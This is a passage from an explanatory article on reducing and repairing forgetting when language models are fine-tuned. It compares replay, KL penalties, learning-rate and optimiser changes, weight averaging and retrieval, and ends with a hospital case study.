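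Shi and colleagues tested how much the choice of inputs matters. The answers in their training data averaged about 30 tokens, and the fine-tuned models began answering everything briefly. When asked for a letter in lowercase urging a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence that began with a capital letter. Scores on four tests that required written answers fell by an average of 35 points, while the score on MMLU, which they calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, fell by 0.4 points.

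They then applied the same KL penalty to different texts. The table shows average changes in percentage points for three models and two subjects:

| Text on which the penalty applied | Gain on new questions | Change in following instructions | Average decline on five general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | −44.9 | 28.1 |
| The new training answers | 14.0 | −43.3 | 20.6 |
| Text the model wrote without a prompt | 15.6 | −14.2 | 9.2 |
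| The model's answers to general instructions | 15.5 | about −3 | 2.4 |

Keeping outputs steady on short factual answers barely helped instruction-following. Kaplan and colleagues had more success with a penalty on the training batch, probably because their test used the same kinds of questions as the batch.

The general instructions covered mathematics, code, academic questions and instruction-following, much like the five tests. The 2.4-point decline may therefore understate the losses in abilities that the instructions didn't cover.

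Kumar and colleagues wanted to protect abilities that nobody had thought to list, so they applied a penalty on sequences of random tokens. Their method compares the average meaning of the model's predicted next tokens with the original model's:

$$\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi_\theta}[\phi(v)]-\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi^*}[\phi(v)]\,\Big\|_2^2$$

The list of numbers $\phi(v)$ represents token $v$, and $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi^*$ are the current and original models' predictions. Similar words have similar lists, so switching from "big" to "large" adds little to the penalty, whereas KL divergence treats the two words as unrelated.

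The experiments used reinforcement learning to train vision-language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Without the method, a model could lose up to 67% of its score on the worst-affected test, even when its average hardly changed. With it, the worst loss in each run was between 0.1% and 9.1%. Random tokens worked less well than varied real examples when there were few of either, but as well or better when there were more. However, the mathematical analysis suggests that protecting abilities close to the new task still requires relevant examples.

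### Replay, with or without the original data

Replay trains the model on old and new material together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$$

If the developer doesn't have the old data, the model can write a substitute before fine-tuning begins. Marek and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct only the marker that starts a document. It wrote texts resembling its pre-training data, such as a report on a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and the start of a Python program. They then fine-tuned it to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. A KL penalty on the self-written texts almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

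The KL penalty worked equally well on public text from another model's training data. But ordinary next-token training on that text caused more forgetting than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this training forces the model to learn another unfamiliar kind of text, whereas the KL penalty only keeps its predictions as they were. Shi and colleagues found a similar effect with next-token training on general instructions. The average decline was 3.1 points when the model trained on its own answers and 7.5 when it trained on the dataset's answers.

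Replay can also protect abilities that the replayed data doesn't cover. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to classify opinions in Chinese and measured its average score on four tests left out of the replay. The score fell by 4.3 points without replay and by 4.0 points with replay of one other task. It rose by 1.1 points with replay of questions and answers that the model had written itself for four tasks.

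Replay adds examples that take time to generate and train on. Shi and colleagues used equal numbers of new and replayed answers in each step, but the replayed ones were about ten times as long. If the total number of examples is fixed, replay displaces new material instead. In a small test, Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of 256 medical questions with replay examples written by the model itself. This cut the worst average loss on other tasks from 1.6 to 0.7 points, but it also cut the gain in medicine from 1.2 to 0.5 points.

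Replay can't help much if the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter. It could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with a KL penalty on its own text. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. Capacity may matter for small models trained for a very long time, even though Kaplan's model could store a million facts about random identifiers with little forgetting.

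### How much to replay

Developers usually fix the share of old material in the training data in advance. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead scores old and new texts and uses the scores to select which ones go into each training batch. An old text's score is how much the model's error on it has risen since training began. A new text's score is the model's current error on it minus the error of a specialist, a copy of the model trained only on the new material.

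Suppose the error on an old mathematics text has risen from 1.5 to 1.9, so it scores 0.4. A new court judgment has an error of 2.0, which the specialist has reduced to 1.7, so it scores 0.3. The mathematics text gets the place because its score is higher. At the start, every old text scores zero, so the model trains almost entirely on new material. By the end of the experiments, old texts filled 19% to 32% of the places.

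A 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model trained on legal text learned as much with this method as with 10% fixed replay, and its drop in scores on tests of older abilities shrank from 6.7 to 4.9 points. The method didn't always beat a well-chosen fixed share. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on German lost 9.1 points without replay, 5.0 with batches selected by a smaller model, and 4.4 with 32% fixed replay. The method mainly saves the developer from trying several shares, but it requires training the specialist and scoring twice as many texts as the model trains on.

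Developers can also combine sources of training data. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super on a mixture that included conversations and reasoning the model had generated, along with some of its original post-training data, which was available because the model's developer had published it.

### Leaving out or rewording unfamiliar examples

If the purpose of fine-tuning is to teach a format, the simplest precaution is to leave out facts the model can't already recall. This prevented most of the forgetting in experiments by Kaplan and colleagues. The developer must first test what the model can recall, which they did by asking each question 20 times.

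Other methods keep every example but reduce the influence of surprising ones. DFT, for instance, scales each token's effect by the probability the model gives it, so a token with a probability of 0.001 has a thousandth of its usual influence. Prashant and colleagues tested four such methods by teaching Qwen3-4B about fictional authors, a subject on which it initially scored 53.5%:

| Method | What it plays down | Accuracy on the authors | Average change on older tests (points) |
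|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 83.5% | −9.6 |
| FLOW | Surprising examples | 77.5% | −8.0 |
| TALR | Surprising tokens | 62.5% | −2.5 |
| DFT | Surprising tokens | 55.8% | −1.1 |
| STM | Surprising tokens, which it leaves out | 53.8% | +0.6 |

With the methods that caused the least forgetting, the model learned almost nothing, because the surprising tokens included the names and facts it was supposed to learn. DFT doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, it gained only 2.9 points on the new questions and lost 30.6 on general tests, slightly more than ordinary fine-tuning lost.

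Rewording a training answer can make it less surprising to the model without removing its content. SDFT has the model reword the answers itself, which small models do badly. In *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead had a somewhat larger model from the same family rewrite the answers, and discarded any rewrite that changed the final answer. Across models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, accuracy on the new tasks averaged 56.4%, compared with 52.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. The average loss on older abilities was 1.1 points, compared with 2.3 for ordinary fine-tuning.

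### Taking smaller steps when the loss is high

FINCH, the method that Prashant and colleagues propose, leaves the examples and their weighting alone and changes the learning rate during training. In plain gradient descent, a step's effect on old answers can't exceed a constant times the learning rate and the size of the gradient. The gradient, in turn, can't exceed a constant times the square root of the loss. For small steps, this gives

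$$\text{forgetting in one step}\;\lesssim\; C\,\eta\,\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{batch}}}$$

FINCH keeps the right-hand side roughly constant by dividing the learning rate by the square root of the recent average loss:

$$\eta=\min\Big\{\eta_{\text{limit}},\ \frac{\eta_0}{\sqrt{\delta+\bar L}}\Big\}$$

Here $\eta_0$ is the base learning rate, $\bar L$ is the recent average loss, $\delta$ is a small number that prevents division by zero, and $\eta_{\text{limit}}$ is the maximum learning rate. When the average loss is 4, the learning rate is half its base value. When the average loss falls to 0.25, the rate is twice its base value, unless that exceeds the maximum. Training therefore starts with small steps and takes larger ones as the loss on the new material falls.

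Qwen3-4B scored 83.3% on questions about the fictional authors with FINCH, almost the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, and its average on older tests rose by 0.1 points. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, fell by 2.6 points, compared with 13.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. The model's calibration also worsened, but by less than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Prashant and colleagues report 93% less forgetting across three tasks and two models, but their calculation offsets losses on some tests with gains on others. Llama 3 8B lost 4.2 points on one test of common sense and 2.6 on MMLU, yet its average loss was only 1.2 points because it improved on another test. The team also chose the settings for the competing methods by performance on the new task alone. Joshi and colleagues showed that choosing settings this way can make ordinary fine-tuning look much more harmful than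 it needs to be.

### Changing one optimiser setting

The proof behind FINCH covers plain gradient descent, but most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight separately. Han and colleagues found that this adjustment can cause forgetting when the new data use a different vocabulary.

The output layer has a row of weights for every token. When a model trains on Korean text, most English tokens are never the correct answer, so each step slightly lowers their scores. These changes are tiny but nearly always go in the same direction. Apart from a separate term for weight decay, AdamW calculates each step as

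$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\hat m$ is a running average of the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is its typical size. If the gradient is always about $10^{-7}$, these two are almost equal. With the default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, the weight moves at about 91% of the full learning rate despite its tiny gradient. Han and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output layer only, which reduces the step to about 0.1% of the learning rate. Weights with larger gradients slow down less.

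Eight models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, were trained on Korean text. In the seven that trained stably at their normal learning rate, the new setting removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting without a clear loss of learning. Across six runs of a 410-million-parameter model, the reduction in forgetting ranged from 5% to 47%, and the runs with the smallest reduction also learned less Korean.

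The setting made less difference when the new data contained mostly familiar words. With English instructions, it removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting in three models. A developer can estimate the risk beforehand by counting the tokens that are common in older text but rare in the new data. The setting also works alongside replay. In one Qwen model, 1% replay alone removed 28% of the forgetting, the setting alone removed 70%, and both together removed 80%. These figures measure how well the models predicted English text and code, so they don't show whether particular facts survived.

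### What each method requires

The experiments used different models, data and measures of forgetting, so their results can't be used to rank the methods overall. The table compares what each method requires and whether it still lets the model learn new facts.

| Method | Old data needed? | Can the model still learn new facts? | Extra computation | Largest model in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
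| EWC | Yes, or a substitute | Yes, but fewer with a stronger penalty | Estimating each weight's importance | 8 billion |
| LoRA | No | Yes, often fewer | None; needs less memory | 8 billion |
| Training only attention layers | No | Almost none | None | 8 billion |
| Subspace Tuning | No | Learns new tasks; facts not tested separately | A small amount, to find the protected directions | 32 billion |
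| Self-distillation from a snapshot | No, but needs familiar questions | Yes | Running a frozen copy during training | 8 billion |
| LDIFS | No | Learns new image categories | Comparing features with the original model's | About 0.3 billion, images only |
| Penalty on random tokens | No | Learns new tasks; facts not tested separately | About 11% more time per step | 8 billion |
| Replay of existing data | Yes, or similar public data | Yes, but fewer if replay displaces new examples | Training on the added examples | 35 billion |
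| Self-generated replay | No; some versions need prompts | Yes, with the same limit | Generating the examples and training on them | 4 billion |
| Leaving out unfamiliar facts | No | No | Testing what the model knows | 8 billion |
| Playing down surprising tokens | No | Usually far fewer | Very little | 8 billion |
| Rewording by a larger relative | No | Learns new tasks; facts not tested separately | Rewriting every answer once | 3 billion |
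| FINCH | No | Yes | Almost none | 8 billion |
| Higher $\epsilon$ for the output layer | No | Learns new text; facts not tested separately | None | 12 billion |

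## Can a damaged model be repaired, and when is it better not to fine-tune?

A developer who still has the original weights can often undo part of the damage from fine-tuning without a full new round of training. These repairs don't always work, and some also remove part of what the model learned from fine-tuning. A developer who only needs to give a model new facts can avoid the problem by putting them in the prompt instead of fine-tuning.

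### Averaging the old and new weights

The simplest repair averages each weight in the fine-tuned model with the same weight in the original:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original set of weights, $\theta_1$ is the fine-tuned set, and $\alpha$ is the share of the fine-tuning to keep, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and fine-tuning moves them from (2.0, 0.0) to (2.6, 0.8). Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights with $\alpha$ = 0.5 gives (2.3, 0.4). Suppose also that error on the old tasks grows in proportion to the squared distance from the original weights, and error on the new task in proportion to the squared distance from the fine-tuned weights. The original and fine-tuned weights are 1 apart, so the average is 0.5 from each, a squared distance of 0.25. The averaged model therefore keeps 75% of the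 improvement on the new task and 25% of the damage to the old ones.

Real networks may not behave this way. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually produces a network no better than an untrained one. The method depends on the error staying low along the whole line between the two sets of weights, which is more likely when one model started from the other.

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) introduced this repair for image models under the name WiSE-FT. Fine-tuning CLIP on ordinary photographs had made it better at classifying photographs but worse at harder versions of the task, such as recognising the same objects in sketches. Averaging raised accuracy on the harder versions by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, and accuracy on photographs by 1.6 points. Wortsman and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ of 0.5 when there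 is no other information. Their tests show that a model can keep one skill under new conditions, which isn't the same as remembering unrelated facts.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested averaging on a 3-billion-parameter language model. As preference training raised the model's reward, its translation and reading comprehension got worse. Averaging the weights from before and after this training gave a better balance between reward and older abilities than nearly all the alternatives, including LoRA, early stopping and penalties on changes to weights or outputs. It also beat replay on two of three tests, even when replay used four times as much old text as preference data. Giving different groups of layers their own $\alpha$ improved the balance further.

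Averaging can also restore variety to a model's answers. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averaged the weights of an early and a late version of a model from the same supervised training run. The averaged model combined the early version's varied answers with the late version's accuracy on the first attempt.

### When averaging fails

Harmon and colleagues had much less success with three released 7-billion-parameter models. Mixing even a small share of the original weights into Qwen2.5-Coder or OpenThinker3 made the model worse, and the damage to OpenThinker3 was severe. An older model, OpenThinker, improved slightly overall but failed a moderate number of questions that the fine-tuned version had answered correctly.

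They suggest two possible reasons. They merged only two sets of weights at a time, whereas earlier researchers often merged eight or more, and their models had probably moved further from the originals during training. The second reason seems more likely, because Wortsman's and Lin's teams also merged only two sets and got good results. *ORBIT* (2026) describes a method that merges weights during training, according to how far the model has moved.

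Averaging can also reduce forgetting simply by reversing the fine-tuning. Thede and colleagues merged legal models of 8 to 14 billion parameters with the chat models they came from. Giving the original model a larger share reduced forgetting but worsened performance on legal tasks. *Model Merging* (2026) describes this kind of repair as common in practice but less systematically studied than other uses of merging. A developer should therefore test several values of $\alpha$ on both old and new tasks, which takes fairly little compute because none requires more training.

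### Undoing only the largest changes

Averaging shrinks every weight change by the same proportion. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, reversed the largest changes completely and kept the rest. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,920 factual questions and found that fewer than 1% of the weights accounted for over 70% of the total change. They then reset the most-changed weights to their original values. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on new questions about the same topics, for models trained on three kinds of fact:

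| Share of weights reset | Facts the model never got right | Facts it usually got right | Facts it nearly always got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 57.7 | 55.2 |
| 10% | 52.1 | 60.0 | 58.2 |
| 20% | 54.8 | 58.9 | 58.7 |
| 40% | 55.4 | 6.9 | 56.5 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Resetting some of the weights helped most after training on unfamiliar facts, which had done the most harm. But the best share of weights to reset depended on the training data, and resetting too many ruined the model.

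The collapse at 60% is surprising, because resetting that many weights reverses almost 99% of the total change and nearly recreates the pre-trained model. The model may still contain the facts but have lost the brief answering style it learned in fine-tuning. A developer who uses this method needs a separate set of questions to find out how many weights to reset.

### A correction that depends on the prompt

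Both repairs use the same weights for every prompt. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and uses a small side network to correct the model's output only on some prompts.

The researchers started with nine models that they had fine-tuned from the same original on different tasks. For each one, they trained a side network that reads the model's internal activity and calculates a correction, $h_{\text{side}}$, to the final hidden state $h$:

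$$h_{\text{repaired}} = h + \lambda(x)\,h_{\text{side}}$$

The gate $\lambda(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt $x$. Training moved it towards 1 for general prompts and towards 0 for prompts from the model's special task. When it is 0, the fine-tuned model answers exactly as it did before the repair.

The researchers then looked for a way to avoid training a new side network for every model. They ran 150 general prompts through the original model and each fine-tuned one, and recorded how far and in what direction fine-tuning had shifted the hidden state at each layer. They trained another network, called a hypernetwork, to turn this record into the weights of a side network for that fine-tuned model. For a new model fine-tuned from the same original, the hypernetwork can produce a repair in under a minute, without examples of the new model's task.

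The main test used three fine-tuned versions of each of two models, none of which the hypernetwork had seen in training. The average scores on 15 general tests were:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 54.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.1 | 45.3 | 51.2 |

Tang and colleagues report that the repaired models reached 93.4% of the originals' general score and kept 99.5% of their performance on the special tasks. But the fine-tuned models already had about 83% of the originals' general score before the repair. The repair recovered roughly three-quarters of the loss in Qwen and half of it in Llama.

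The repair didn't always restore performance on knowledge tests. Training Llama to classify contract clauses cut its MMLU score from 64.0% to 28.1%, close to guessing, and the repair raised it only to 28.4%. On some other tests, repaired models scored well above the originals. The side networks had trained on labelled examples for the same benchmarks, so part of the improvement was probably new learning rather than recovery. Using one side network for all the Qwen models lowered the general score by only 2.2 points, which suggests that most of the benefit didn't depend on fitting the repair to each model.

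All the fine-tuned models in these tests used LoRA, so a developer has a simpler option, which is to use LoRA's added weights only for specialised requests. Switching them off restores the original model exactly. The main comparison doesn't include this option.

All these repairs require the original weights, so customers of closed commercial services can't use them. Before HyperRepair's hypernetwork can repair a model, someone must also fine-tune several others from the same original model and train a side network for each.

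### Putting the facts in the prompt

Retrieval gives a model information without changing its weights. A program splits a collection of documents into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the program turns it into an embedding $e_q$ and compares it with the embedding $e_b$ of each passage:

$$\text{score}(b,q) = e_b^\top e_q$$

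Retrieval adds the highest-scoring passages to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. Updating a fact only requires changing the document. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) points out that updating facts in a model's weights is expensive, and that answers drawn from the weights are hard to trace to a source.

In an early comparison, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about events that were too recent for three 7-billion-parameter models to have learned about. They continued pre-training each model on Wikipedia passages about the events, with ten rewordings of each passage, or let it retrieve the passages. The models' accuracy, in percent, was:

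| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original with retrieval | Fine-tuned with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 58.8 | 87.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 39.2 | 58.5 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 56.6 | 87.6 | 82.6 |

Retrieval worked much better than fine-tuning, and adding fine-tuning to retrieval lowered accuracy by 4.5 to 6.5 points. But the test favoured retrieval, because GPT-4 had written the questions from passages in the collection, so the collection always contained the answer. Training methods have also improved since 2023, and self-distillation was later much more successful at teaching a model about recent natural disasters.

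Rewording the training text helped Ovadia's models learn, but it can also increase forgetting. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) describes a similar experiment with recent news. Accuracy on seven older tasks tended to fall as the number of reworded versions rose from 1 to 40. Retrieval avoids this risk because it leaves the weights unchanged.

### What retrieval costs

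The model can't use a passage that the search misses. Suppose the search finds the right passage 90% of the time, and the model answers 95% of questions correctly with it and 40% without it. Its accuracy is then 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40%, or 89.5%. Irrelevant and repeated passages can also mislead the model. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) notes that similarity search is poorly suited to questions that require several linked facts. Most earlier comparisons of retrieval with fine-tuning tested single facts or open-ended writing, according to *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026), so their results may not apply to these harder questions.

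Retrieval can put the right passage in the prompt, but *FineTuneBench* (2024) cites evidence that models don't reliably use supplied information, especially when it conflicts with what they learned in pre-training. Retrieval also makes every prompt longer. Five passages of 300 tokens each add 1,500 tokens to a question that might have only 20, and the user pays for the extra tokens every time.

Retrieval also doesn't train a skill. A manual in the prompt can explain how to write a report, but if the model can't follow the instructions consistently, improving the search won't help.

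### Fine-tuning can undo earlier corrections

Developers can also correct individual facts by knowledge editing, which calculates a small change to the weights that makes the model give a new answer. Later fine-tuning may undo the correction. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested 254 combinations of models, editing methods and training settings. In one case, after 1,000 edits, Llama 2 7B's success rate on the edited facts was 93.2%. After fine-tuning on common-sense questions, it fell to 50.5% with LoRA and 24.4% with full fine-tuning. Some models were much more stable. In the same test, GPT-J's rate fell only from 99.3% to 99.0% after full fine-tuning.

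When an edit disappears, the model doesn't always return to its old answer. In one example, an edit changed the model's answer about where an engraver worked from Paris to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the model answered "London".

Freezing the edited layers didn't protect the edits. In a test with 100 edits, the success rate was 96% before fine-tuning. It was 98% after the researchers fine-tuned all the layers, but only 72% after they fine-tuned just the layers they hadn't edited. They suggest that training fewer layers causes larger changes in each one, which disrupts edits that depend on several layers working together. A developer who needs both editing and fine-tuning should therefore fine-tune first, or at least retest every edit after fine-tuning.

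### A hospital's decision

A hospital might want a model to write discharge reports in its own format, using its current drug list. Fine-tuning suits the format, which rarely changes and appears in thousands of the hospital's past reports. The drug list is better supplied through retrieval because it changes every week, it has to be exact, and doctors need to see where each entry came from.

Fine-tuning on the drug list could also make the model confuse drugs with similar names, such as hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, and hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. That mistake could harm a patient. Similarity search might confuse them too, so the program should look up each drug by its exact name or code.

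The hospital should first try a general model with the rules of the report format and a few sample reports in the prompt. A specialised medical model isn't necessarily safer, since the general models hallucinated less in the comparison by Kim and colleagues. If the reports the model writes are good enough, the hospital has no reason to fine-tune.

If they aren't, the hospital could fine-tune at a low learning rate on past reports. Each training prompt should include the patient's notes and the drug-list entries the report needs, so the model learns to use the list instead of memorising old doses. In some examples, an entry should be missing and the report should note its absence, because training only on complete answers can stop a model from flagging missing information. Adding general training data won't necessarily prevent forgetting. When Thede and colleagues replaced their legal data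 with general instructions, the models forgot less in some areas and more in others.

Before release, the hospital should run the same checks on the original and fine-tuned models, giving both of them the drug list:

| Check | How to test it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Score the layout separately from the content | Correct information in an unusable report, or the reverse |
| Medical knowledge | Ask the same questions before and after training, both in the report format and as ordinary questions | Forgotten facts, or facts the model can't reach in the new format |
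| Drug search | Count how often the right entry reaches the prompt, including for drugs with similar names | Missing or mistaken entries |
| Use of the list | Include entries that differ from older medical advice | Outdated doses from pre-training |
| Missing information | Mix complete notes with notes that lack a dose or an allergy record | Invented details, or unnecessary refusals |
| Sources | Check that each statement about a drug cites the right entry | Citations that don't support the report |
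| Historical bias | Change only the patient's sex or ethnicity where it isn't medically relevant | Unequal treatment copied from past reports |

The check on sources matters even though the model is given the list, because supervised training on legal data lowered citation scores by 4.6% to 8.2% in all three model families in Thede's experiments.

Even if the hospital finds no wrong doses in 300 test reports, the true error rate could be as high as about 1% (the upper 95% confidence limit), so a doctor should still check every dose.

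If the fine-tuned model has lost medical knowledge, the hospital could retrain it more gently or average its weights with the original model's, but it would have to repeat all the checks. If fine-tuning raises the share of correctly formatted reports only from 96% to 98%, the hospital would do better to keep the original model and fix the layout with ordinary template software.
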